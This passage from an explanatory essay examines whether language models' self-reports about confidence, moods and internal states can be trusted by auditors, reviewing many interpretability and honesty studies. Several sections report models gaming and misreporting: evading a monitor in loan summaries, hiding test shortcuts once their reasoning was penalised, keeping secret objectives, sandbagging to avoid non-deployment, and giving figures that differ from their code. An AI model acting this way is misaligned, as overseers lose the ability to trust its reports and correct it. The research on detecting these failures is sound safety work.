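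| Model | Found the altered word | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would have been right 10 percent of the time. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13 percent of the unaltered prompts.

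Zou and colleagues also traced the answer to particular attention heads, which are components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Thirty-two heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, influence whether the model reports a change at all. One or two in a later layer, the router heads, help select the position. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads their outputs from a run with a change at one word, and the router heads their outputs from a run with a change at a different word. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 percent. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models answered "none" more often, even though the router heads still carried the location. An answer of "none" is therefore poor evidence that the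 network contains no trace of a change.

Zou and colleagues argue that these models detect more than the presence of something odd, because they almost never identified the right position when random vectors of the same length were injected. Accuracy was 0.8 percent for Qwen, 6.7 percent for Llama and zero for Gemma. However, the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers searched a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best, but did not select the random vectors this way.

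A related study suggests that models can sometimes locate random vectors well. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. The model was right 89.6 percent of the time. Half of the vectors were random and half represented concepts, so even if the model located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79 percent of the random ones. The task was easier in some ways, because each injection covered a whole sentence and the model could not answer "none".

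Rubin and colleagues also found that the location of a change is easy to read from a network. Early in pretraining, a simple probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1 percent). Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe identified it 37 percent of the time. So a model that reports the location correctly may be picking up an obvious trace, and its success gives little reason to trust its reports about less obvious matters, such as why it chose an answer.

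### Choices and reports with a common cause

Injected vectors are artificial, so Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied preferences that a model had learned. They invented 100 characters and gave each a hidden set of weights for choosing between products with five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might be choosing a washing machine by noise, price and three other things. The value of an option x is

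$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

where pᵢ is the weight on attribute i and the fraction says how far x lies along that attribute's range. Suppose only noise and price matter, with weights of −100 and −40. A machine a fifth of the way up the noise range and nine tenths up the price range scores −20 − 36 = −56. A cheaper, louder one at 0.6 and 0.1 scores −60 − 4 = −64, so Gregor buys the quieter machine.

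The researchers trained Qwen3 32B only on the characters' choices and never showed it the weights they had set. In separate conversations, they asked it to make choices as a character and to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They estimated the weights behind its choices statistically. Early in training, these estimates correlated at 0.82 with the weights the researchers had set, but the model's reports correlated at only 0.25 with the estimates. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports improved much more than the choices, although the researchers had not trained the model to report anything.

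Atkinson and colleagues now had two versions of a model that behaved alike but differed in how well they described themselves. On top of each version, they trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for new characters. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They compared the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. For example, if an adapter had three parts, contributions of (3, 1, 0) to choosing and (3, 0, 1) to reporting would have a similarity of 0.9. If the contributions to reporting were (0, 1, 3) instead, the similarity would be 0.1. Across 32 pairs of adapters, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not. Both kinds of model relied most on layer 38 for reporting.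 The accurate models also relied most on layer 38 for choosing, while the inaccurate ones relied mainly on layer 49.

Researchers can apply this test without understanding the reports. Even if the model wrote them in an unknown code, researchers could still check whether the parts of the model that produced the reports also produced its choices. Quine's linguist had no comparable way to learn about a sentence's causes before translating it. But the test cannot replace translation, because a shared cause shows only that a report and a choice depend on the same thing, not what the report means. Atkinson and colleagues also needed reports they could read to determine which models were accurate.

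The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test separates the groups better than it classifies individual models. A low score is weak evidence against a model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some accurate models with low scores may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but have a separate cause.

### Happy, interested, focused or impulsive

These experiments each examined one internal fact at a time, but Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared reports with several states at once. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was "right now", and asked similar questions about being interested, focused and impulsive. They also trained a probe for each state. For the happiness probe, for example, they instructed a model to respond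 happily or sadly and took the difference between the average activations, adjusted for how much each activation varied.

The ratings did depend on these states. Steering a model along the direction for a state moved the rating of that state the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, and random matching among the four probes would give 8 on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rise of one standard deviation on the interest probe went with a rise of 0.77 standard deviations in the happiness rating, compared with 0.10 for the happiness probe.

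A finer measure than counting which probe best matched each rating shows a little specificity. Relative to the other probes, ratings were more strongly associated with their own probes under the correct labels than when Martorell and Bianchi shuffled the probes among the four states. But on average a rating was still more strongly associated with the best of the other three probes than with its own. Similarity between the directions explained only about 3 percent of these associations with other probes.

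The ratings were not very specific to the model either. When Martorell and Bianchi asked the same models how happy the user and "the assistant" each seemed, a model's rating of itself was almost as closely associated with its rating of the user as with its rating of the assistant. Larger models distinguished themselves from users somewhat better, but their ratings were no more specific to the state asked about. All eight models were small by current standards, so this may not hold for the largest ones.

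### The effect of asking

Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking a rating question changes what the question is supposed to measure. They compared each probe's reading as the model began to answer the question with its reading at the same point after the user's real next message. The readings differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings just as much, so the question's subject did not cause the shift.

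The ratings matched the probe readings taken after the question better than those taken over the model's previous reply. Averaged over models, the association between a rating and its own probe ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 before the question and from 0.09 to 0.33 after it. If "right now" in "I am happy right now" refers to the moment of answering, some ratings may be fairly accurate. But an auditor who wants to know what state the model was in while it helped the user would learn very little from them. Similarly, some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so a correct reading at the clinic is a bad guide to their pressure at home.

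Even the better fit after the question may make the ratings look more accurate than they are. The activations at that point are already producing the number, so a probe might partly be detecting the rating the model is about to give.

Confidence may be less fragile than these moods. Kumaran and colleagues showed with their transplants that something stored just after an answer influences the later confidence rating. They did not compare this effect with the effect on reports of other states, such as familiarity with the topic. Their result is therefore evidence that the ratings are grounded in an internal state, but it doesn't show whether the effect is specific to confidence.

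### A state that researchers call pain

Models can also fail to mention a state that strongly affects them. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) took a direction that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other things, and added it to three models' activations while they did neutral tasks. Ferrara then asked the models whether anything had changed. Because the direction also alters what a model writes, Ferrara repeated the question with the altered text but normal activations. Only a difference between the two answers would show that the model was reporting its state rather than rereading its own words.

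Qwen2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with a pain direction added to its activations, and two smaller models hardly ever did. Yet a probe placed where the model begins its report distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy. The added direction also affected decisions. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials under the pain direction and 16 to 29 percent under the sadness direction. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) had earlier reported that eight models failed to describe other changes to their activations.

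These models might have been unable to report the state because it was no longer active when Ferrara asked, so Ferrara kept the direction on during the question and the answer. At a high strength, Llama 3.1 8B then named pain in 38 percent of its reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38 percent of cases when it judged a neutral passage that someone else had written. Without that comparison, its answers about itself would have looked like successful introspection.

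It is less clear that "pain" is the right word for the state. When steered with the pain direction, Llama completed sentences beginning "I feel" with words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and never with words for physical pain. An unsteered model that read the altered answers of Qwen2.5 7B found sadness in 72.5 percent of them and pain in 25 percent. "Sadness" might therefore be the better word, though Ferrara's scoring would count a report of it as wrong. When Ferrara kept the direction on at the high strength during the question, 69 percent of Qwen's reports about itself read as sadness, but so did 77 percent of its judgements of the neutral passage. In the original test, where the direction was off during the question, Qwen nearly always said that nothing had changed, which was false whatever the state is called.

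Detecting a state and identifying it are also separate abilities. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that in models that take images as well as text, adding a direction for "yes" could make a model say more often that it had detected an injected concept, without helping it name the concept. The models often described the concept as something visible in the picture.

### A tool that changes nothing

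A report can also change when the only difference is what the model has read. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It also had a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that it had worked.

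Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after a model used the tool. In one case, Claude's report changed from "frustrated", with a rating of 5, to "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3, although it was no closer to finishing. A tool that only reported the system's status had a smaller effect or none. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description was mainly responsible. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to rate only task progress and ignore such language.

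Szeider concludes that the ratings don't reliably track the state of the task. This is convincing, but the ratings may not have been about the task. A person who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill may be right, even though the injury is unchanged. Szeider acknowledges that reading about a reset might likewise have changed something in the model that the ratings tracked correctly. However, two of the models still gave lower ratings after using the tool despite being told to rate only progress, which weakens this defence.

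### Caused by a state without being about it

Together, the mood ratings and the steering results pose a problem for anyone who thinks that a report is about whatever causes it. Suppose a model has two states, happiness h and interest i, each between −2 and 2, and rates its happiness by the rule

$$r = 4 + 0.2h + 0.6i$$

Steering happiness from its lowest value to its highest raises the rating by 0.8 points, so the report is grounded in happiness by Lindsey's second criterion. But steering interest in the same way raises the rating by 2.4 points. The rule therefore gives a higher rating when the model is rather unhappy but very interested (5, with h = −1 and i = 2) than when it is very happy but bored (3.2, with h = 2 and i = −2).

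We could say that the rating is about happiness and often misleading, or that it is about interest and somewhat more accurate. We could also say that it is about the combination 0.2h + 0.6i, which it follows perfectly. If a report is about whatever it tracks best, then the rating is about this combination and could never be wrong. This is the same problem as with the frog and the bees, because a simple causal theory makes "happy" mean whatever mixture the model uses.

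A realist who appeals to function can avoid this result by finding out what training selected the rating to track. That may be difficult, since models learned "happy" mostly from text about people, and posttraining may have rewarded a cheerful tone whatever the activations were. An interpretationist would look for other behaviour that fits one reading better, such as seeking out tasks that raise h rather than i. If the model sought out both kinds, the reading could remain indeterminate. Davidson's presumption that speakers know what they mean does not settle the reading either, because it gives no reason to think that one particular state underlies a rating.

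"I am happy" can still have its ordinary meaning, that the speaker is happy, whichever mixture of states produced it. The rule doesn't determine which fact about the network an auditor should compare with the sentence. A deflationist like Egan would let the auditor's purpose decide. A developer who wants to catch gloomy replies could compare the rating with h, while one who wants to predict when the model will lose track of a long task would do better with i.

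### Better training or a better probe

A realist can reply that these experiments show only that current models report badly or that current probes measure the wrong thing, and that either fault might be temporary. The models that Zou and colleagues tested could already give quite specific reports, since they could often identify which of ten words had changed.

Training can make a report more specific, within limits. Ferrara trained adapters on examples that had identical text and differed only in their activations. The models then named the injected state correctly on every new task, including pain, which they had almost never mentioned before. But when Ferrara trained Qwen2.5 7B on six directions and tested it on others, the model reported sadness as pain in every trial and anger as fear in 70 percent. It had learned to tell the trained states apart but not to name new ones. Ferrara notes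 that the training never rewarded the missing labels, so the model might have recognised sadness as different but had no practised way to say so. Rubin and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports can depend on signals merely correlated with the right one, and that training on altered activations reduces this problem.

However, training a model to use "happy" for h alone changes the model. Its later ratings may be about h, but that does not show what its earlier ratings were about. A better probe could show this, because it would measure a state that was already there. The Othello experiments are an encouraging precedent, because changing the labels was enough to make simple probes work.

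The mood experiment gives some reason to look for a better label for what the ratings track. Martorell and Bianchi checked that steering along each probe made a model's replies sound happier, more interested and so on, and an independent model could detect the difference. But whatever makes replies sound happy may not be what determines the model's happiness ratings. The four ratings also rose and fell together, while the four probes did not. A single unmeasured state could explain this, such as a general sense that the conversation is going well. If so, the ratings might still track a specific state, but one that none of the questions named.

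The models might also give higher numbers to every question at some points in a conversation. Ratings of impulsivity rose along with the others, which fits this explanation slightly better, since impulsivity is not obviously a good thing. A researcher could test it by also asking each model how sad it is. If the ratings track how well the conversation seems to be going, sadness should fall as happiness rises, whereas a habit of giving higher numbers would raise both.

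## What auditors can conclude from self-reports

A false self-report can be a mistake or a lie, and an auditor will want to know which. Better training may correct a model that misjudges itself, but a model that misleads people on purpose may also mislead the auditor. To call a report a lie, the auditor has to say what the model believed when it made the report, which raises again the disputes about what a model's states represent.

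### Mistake or lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can rarely justify such claims at present. They consider tools meant to detect when a model is trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test such a tool, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Each label depends on what the model believes and wants, which is hard to establish and may be underdetermined.

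It can be hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be doing either. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which decided on them. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get round the monitor, or only picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, but say that finding out would take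 further work.

Role play also makes labels doubtful. In one prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. MASK would score the reply as dishonest, although an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher, but it seldom gave that answer for prompts from real users.

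A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept saying so under questioning, and changed its answer only when given convincing contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's training). Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original instruction may have altered Gemini's belief about which model it was. If so, Gemini was honestly reporting a false belief when it said "I am Qwen".

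Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance to decide what a model believes. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. For example, we can safely assume that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and its only actions in a chat are its words. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards shows how many combinations of beliefs and desires can then fit those words.

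Smith and colleagues also accept some indeterminacy. Someone who arrives at work without her keycard says she left it at home. There may be no deeper fact about whether she believes it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. The indeterminacy is fairly harmless here because the card is at home in every version. An auditor has a more serious problem if the model believes its own report under one good interpretation and disbelieves it under another.

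They assess five ways round these problems. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deception, which would avoid having to establish a motive, but they would still have to establish that the model disbelieves what it says. They could rely on written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive, but they would then label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intention. They could train a false belief into a model, but they would have to check that it had taken hold, using the same methods as for any other belief. They could look for agents whose actions contradict their words, though cases that arise naturally have more competing explanations. Finally, a detector that works on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but nobody can confirm this without a clear example of a strategic lie.

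peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and called this lying. Anyone can confirm that the descriptions were false by reading the code, but it is harder to tell whether the model meant to mislead. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, it took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, and in 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. The figures for the previous version were 57 and 53 percent. We would expect Fable 5.2's larger drop if it were acting strategically, but also if it had learned to respond to words like "benchmark". The result is also tentative, and it concerns shortcuts rather than false descriptions.

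Rathkopf (2026) argues in *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?* that psychological descriptions of models can be literally true and still mislead, because ordinary psychological words carry assumptions about agency, stability and accountability that fit humans but not current systems. An auditor can often avoid the problem by leaving psychological words out. For example, a developer can act on the finding that "the model gave numbers that differ from those in its code", whether or not the model lied.

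### One hundred answers

Even leaving lying aside, an auditor has to choose a reading of a self-report before judging whether it is accurate. Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions, and each time the model reasons in writing, gives an answer and adds "I am 80 percent sure." The figures here are invented. The network gives its final answers a mean probability of 0.92. When the auditor asks the same questions in new conversations, the model repeats its answer 79 percent of the time. It is right on 61 of the 100 questions. The output probability can be higher than the agreement between runs because it is measured after the model has written reasoning that leads to the answer, and a new run may reason differently.

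| Reading of "I am 80 percent sure" | What the auditor measures | Error in the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 92% | 12 points too low | Underconfident |
| Rerun | 79% | 1 point too high | Accurate |
| Track record | 61% | 19 points too high | Overconfident |
| Character | Whether the assistant acts as if fairly sure | Depends on its conduct | Open |
| Hedge | Nothing | None | Neither accurate nor inaccurate |

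Real models show similar gaps. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the accuracy of two GPT-4 models was well below the probability of the key word in their answers, except where that probability was above 0.99999. Even when the probability was around 0.9, the models could easily change their answers when asked to think again. On one set of logic problems, their stated confidence was always 100.

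The good result on the rerun reading is also less impressive than it looks, because the model gives the same figure for every question. Suppose it always repeats its answer on 58 of the 100 questions and repeats it half the time on the other 42. The average repeat rate is then 58 + 21 = 79 percent, so "80 percent" is almost exactly right on average, but it is 20 points too low for each of the 58 questions and 30 points too high for each of the 42.

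None of these verdicts shows that the model lied. On the track-record reading, the auditor would need evidence that the model had a lower estimate of its chances when it said "80 percent". A probe that read 61 percent from the model's activations would be some evidence, but the auditor would also have to show that the model relied on that estimate, for example in deciding when to look things up.

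### Changing one quantity at a time

The auditor can learn more by changing these quantities separately and seeing whether the stated figure follows.

| Change | Output probability | Agreement between runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model's reasoning with text that argues more firmly for the same answer | Rises | Same | Same |
| Train the model to settle on one wrong answer where it used to give several | Rises | Rises | Same |
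| Ask who holds an office after a change that the model has not heard about | Same | Same | Falls |

If the model's stated confidence rises when the auditor strengthens the reasoning, it could be following the output probability or the tone of the text, but it is not simply following accuracy or agreement between runs. If it rises only after the training on wrong answers, output probability is a poor explanation, because strengthening the reasoning raised that too. Agreement between runs and familiarity with the answer remain possible explanations, because the training increases both. To separate them, the auditor could have the model read the wrong answer many times in texts that call it a mistake, which should make the answer familiar without making the model give it.

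A change of office-holder alters nothing inside the model, so its stated confidence will stay the same while its accuracy falls. The report may still have been about whether the model was right, just as a letter that says "My sister is well" is still about the sister if she falls ill after the writer posts it. Failing this test shows that the report does not track the facts in these circumstances. That rules out a reading of the report only for someone who thinks a report must be about whatever it tracks.

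Temperature affects how often the program draws an answer, but the program applies it after the network has finished its calculation. So if the auditor shows the model the same answer at two temperatures and asks how confident it is, the network computes the same reply. That reply cannot be tracking the probability with which the program drew the answer, but it could still be tracking the probability before temperature is applied.

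Researchers also use temperature to correct probabilities. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies it when using output probabilities to predict whether answers are right, because models are not always well calibrated. With two possible answers, a temperature of about 5.5 would lower a probability of 0.92 to 0.61. An auditor who adopts the output-probability reading therefore has to choose a temperature before judging a report, since the same report could count as too low at one temperature and too high at another.

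Experiments on real models suggest that neither output probability nor accuracy fully explains stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that activations just before the answer explained 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 percent of the variation in a confidence score based on token probabilities. Most of the variation they explained in each measure was not explained by the other measure. The same activations were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues found that transplants after the answer changed the stated confidence, but they found no such effect at the point where the model was about to produce the answer. They suggest that the model makes a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. An auditor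 might test "this answer fits the question" as a sixth reading.

### Training reports on checkable facts

A developer can also try to give self-reports a definite content by training the model to report correctly. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed training models on many questions about themselves whose answers developers can check, such as how likely they are to get a question right. They hoped that models would learn to answer from their internal states and would keep doing so on questions nobody can check, such as whether they feel pain. They also proposed limiting incentives to imitate people, comparing reports across contexts and similar models, and looking for plausible internal causes. They were not confident that this would work, and they recognised that the training might change the states it was meant to reveal.

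For confidence, one way to do this is to reward the model according to how close its stated figure c comes to the outcome y, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is 1 − (c − y)² and the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The average score is highest when c equals p. In the invented example, always saying "80 percent" would score 0.726 on average, and always saying "61 percent" would score 0.762. But a developer could instead set y to 1 whenever a new run gave the same answer, and the best constant figure would then be 79 percent. The model would say "I am sure" after either kind of training, but a realist who ties content to selection would say the words were about different things in each case.

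Training a model to report honestly on one subject can also make it more honest about very different ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. They used 770 short examples in which the model answered a school-level question, wrongly in half the cases, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told them to keep it confidential. When asked whether they had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it and the trained model nearly always admitted it. When the trained model had no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1 percent of trials. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details of the secret objective,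 depending on the task.

Li and colleagues counted an admission as correct if they had given the model a secret objective, whether or not the model achieved it. Success rates for achieving the objective ranged from 45 to 100 percent, so an auditor who took "I have a secret objective" to mean that the model had done harm would sometimes be wrong.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues bears on what the trained words mean. They chose very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70 percent of the time. They took this to show that it believed the wrong answer. Most of the gain in honesty on other tasks disappeared when they trained the model to call the correct answer true, but much of it came back when they trained the model to call its own wrong answer true. They concluded that it matters more for the admissions to match the model's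 beliefs than to match the facts. But they identified its beliefs by what it repeated, so "my answer was true" could equally have come to mean "I would give that answer again". That reading is as hard to rule out here as it is for "I am 80 percent sure".

### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different design, in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and receive another for admitting it.

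On tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI's definition suggests that this is a share of all cases rather than of violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 40 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11 percent of its violations. An auditor needs both the unconfessed share of all cases and the unconfessed share of violations to judge how far to trust a report of no violations.

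OpenAI also trained the model with a judge that was bad at counting words. When a letter had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at noticing failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model eventually admitted nearly every failure in them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge, it gets more reward on average by fooling the judge. Admitting this afterwards is easy, and so is checking the admission. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it gets more reward on average than a cover story that works half the time.

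It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. When misconduct had occurred, the main change was that the model more often called it a failure, where previously it might have said it was unsure. The model may have become more honest, or just more thorough. For many purposes an auditor will welcome either, but only greater honesty would be a reason to expect the model to admit misconduct when it could gain by hiding it.

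### Outside the trained cases

A realist might say that training gives a confession its function, and so its content, much as evolution gave a function to the state that triggers a frog's tongue. But it is again hard to say which function. The judge had no independent record of what the model had done, so training rewarded confessions that the judge found convincing. In most training cases, those confessions were probably also true. The function of "I did not follow this instruction" might therefore be to report a failure, or to report what a judge would accept as a failure. These two functions differ when the model has evidence of a failure that no judge could confirm.

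One of OpenAI's tests comes close to such a case. OpenAI told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. On this test, unlike most of the others, the confessions seemed to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. A judge can check the answers more easily than the motive, so the result fits the idea that confessions had come to cover what a judge could verify. However, this is only one test, and many of the cases were borderline.

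The work on hidden objectives is better evidence that a general habit can spread, because none of the training examples contained a secret instruction. But the habit may not have been truthfulness alone. After the training, the model obeyed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 61 percent of tests, down from 72 percent. A model that gives less weight to instructions will also be more likely to break an order to keep a secret. Li and colleagues think this probably helped but was not the main cause, and they recommend tests in which an honest answer breaks no instruction. They also warn that their results may not apply to objectives a model acquired in training, because the model may be unable to put them into words.

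A realist can still argue that a function extends to new situations. A smoke alarm designed and tested in kitchens has the same function in a garage, even if nobody considered garages. The argument works if the mechanism that produced accurate confessions in training also produces them in the new task. A researcher might check this by adapting Atkinson and colleagues' method, which compares the parts of a network behind choices with those behind reports. If a different part of the network produces the words in the new task, their history in training is a weak reason to assign them the same content.

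An interpretationist would put less weight on the history and ask whether the trained reading makes sense of what the model does in the new task. A deflationist would treat success in training as a reason to try the same description, and drop it if it stopped being useful. All of them would need results from the new task. Barak and colleagues add that such results may still miss something, since a model might answer every question honestly and leave out whatever nobody thought to ask about.

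### When training breaks a reading

Later training can also invalidate a reading that used to work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search it for remarks about exploiting a flaw in a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a small training run put pressure on this reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so its figures do not describe Argon itself.

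Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without visible reasoning to put pressure on, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

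An auditor who only counted mentions of shortcuts would have thought the model was behaving better when it was probably behaving worse. A transcript without a mention had also become weaker evidence that the model had not taken a shortcut. Suppose the model took shortcuts on 200 of 1,000 tasks at the start, and never mentioned a shortcut it had not taken. It would have left about 22 shortcuts unmentioned, so 3 percent of the 822 transcripts without a mention would have contained one. If the number of shortcuts then rose by 26 percent to 252, the model would have left about 92 unmentioned, and 11 percent of the 840 transcripts without a mention would have contained one.

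Remarks about exploiting a test still described exploiting a test, but an auditor could not infer good conduct from their absence. These figures do not show whether the model was following a strategy to hide its shortcuts. A penalty can suppress a phrase without any plan on the model's part, much as it produced harsher wording about loan applicants. Either way, an auditor should record which version of a model a reading was tested on, and test the reading again after further training.

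### What different auditors may assert

Suppose a realist, an interpretationist and a deflationist have each audited the model that outputs "I am 80 percent sure". They have the same data, including an experiment in which transplanting activations changed the stated percentage.

| Statement in the audit | Realist | Interpretationist | Deflationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model said "80 percent" 100 times and was right 61 times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
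| It repeated its answers 79 percent of the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state stored after the answer helps to cause the figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The figure is about being right | If training selected it to track right answers | If this reading fits the model's conduct better than its rivals do | If this description suits what readers will do with the figure |
| The model is overconfident | If tracking right answers is the figure's function | If no equally good reading makes the figure accurate | For readers who want to know whether answers are right |
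| The model lied | If it had a contrary belief, as fixed by that state's function, and aimed to mislead | If the best interpretation includes a contrary belief and an aim to mislead | If "lied" is a useful summary of findings that the audit also sets out |

They can also agree to expect about 61 percent of new answers marked "80 percent sure" to be right, if the new questions resemble the old ones. This forecast doesn't depend on what "80 percent sure" means, and it may be all that a user needs.

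They would respond differently if the evidence did not favour one reading. The realist would say the model may well be overconfident but nobody has found out yet, and would probably ask the developer for its training records. The interpretationist would look for further behaviour to break the tie and, if none did, should say there is no fact about whether the model is overconfident. The deflationist would ask who is going to read the audit. These differences could matter if a contract or regulation forbade a model to misstate its confidence. The realist could not yet say whether the developer had complied, the interpretationist might conclude that there was no fact about whether it had, and the deflationist would need to know what the rule was for.

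### Choosing a convenient reading

A critic may object that if content depends on someone's purpose, a developer can choose the purpose that makes its model look best. In the example, the developer could say that "80 percent sure" is about reruns and report an error of one point, while an auditor who disliked the company could say it is about the track record and report an error of 19 points.

The danger is greater if people choose a reading after seeing the results. Suppose a model's figures mean nothing but have a 20 percent chance of passing the test for each of four readings. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. Results for real readings tend to be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 20 percent.

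Part of the reply is that people's purposes determine which question they ask but not its answer, as in Egan's Dow Jones example. Once an auditor has decided to measure how often the model's answers are right, the result is 61 percent regardless of what anyone wants. Realists must also choose which stage of training gave a phrase its function, and a developer could favour the stage that suits it.

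Before seeing any results, the auditor can also write down who will use the reports and for what decisions, which quantity "80 percent sure" will stand for, what "I" refers to, which questions and settings the test will use, and how large an error counts as failure. Medical researchers do something similar when they register their trials in advance.

This does not help if the purpose itself is convenient for the developer. A developer that already knows its model repeats itself reliably could register the rerun reading in good faith. The purpose should therefore come from the people who will rely on the reports. Suppose a user gains 1 unit by acting on a right answer and loses 2 by acting on a wrong one, so that acting is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above two thirds. A user who takes "80 percent sure" at face value will act on all 100 answers and expect to gain 80 − 40 = 40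 units. But only 61 of the answers are right, so the user will lose 78 − 61 = 17. That is a good reason to test the track record, whichever reading the developer or auditor prefers. A user who sorts documents with the model, and cares mainly that it sorts them the same way each time, has a good reason to test reruns. If the same sentence reaches both users, the audit should report both results.

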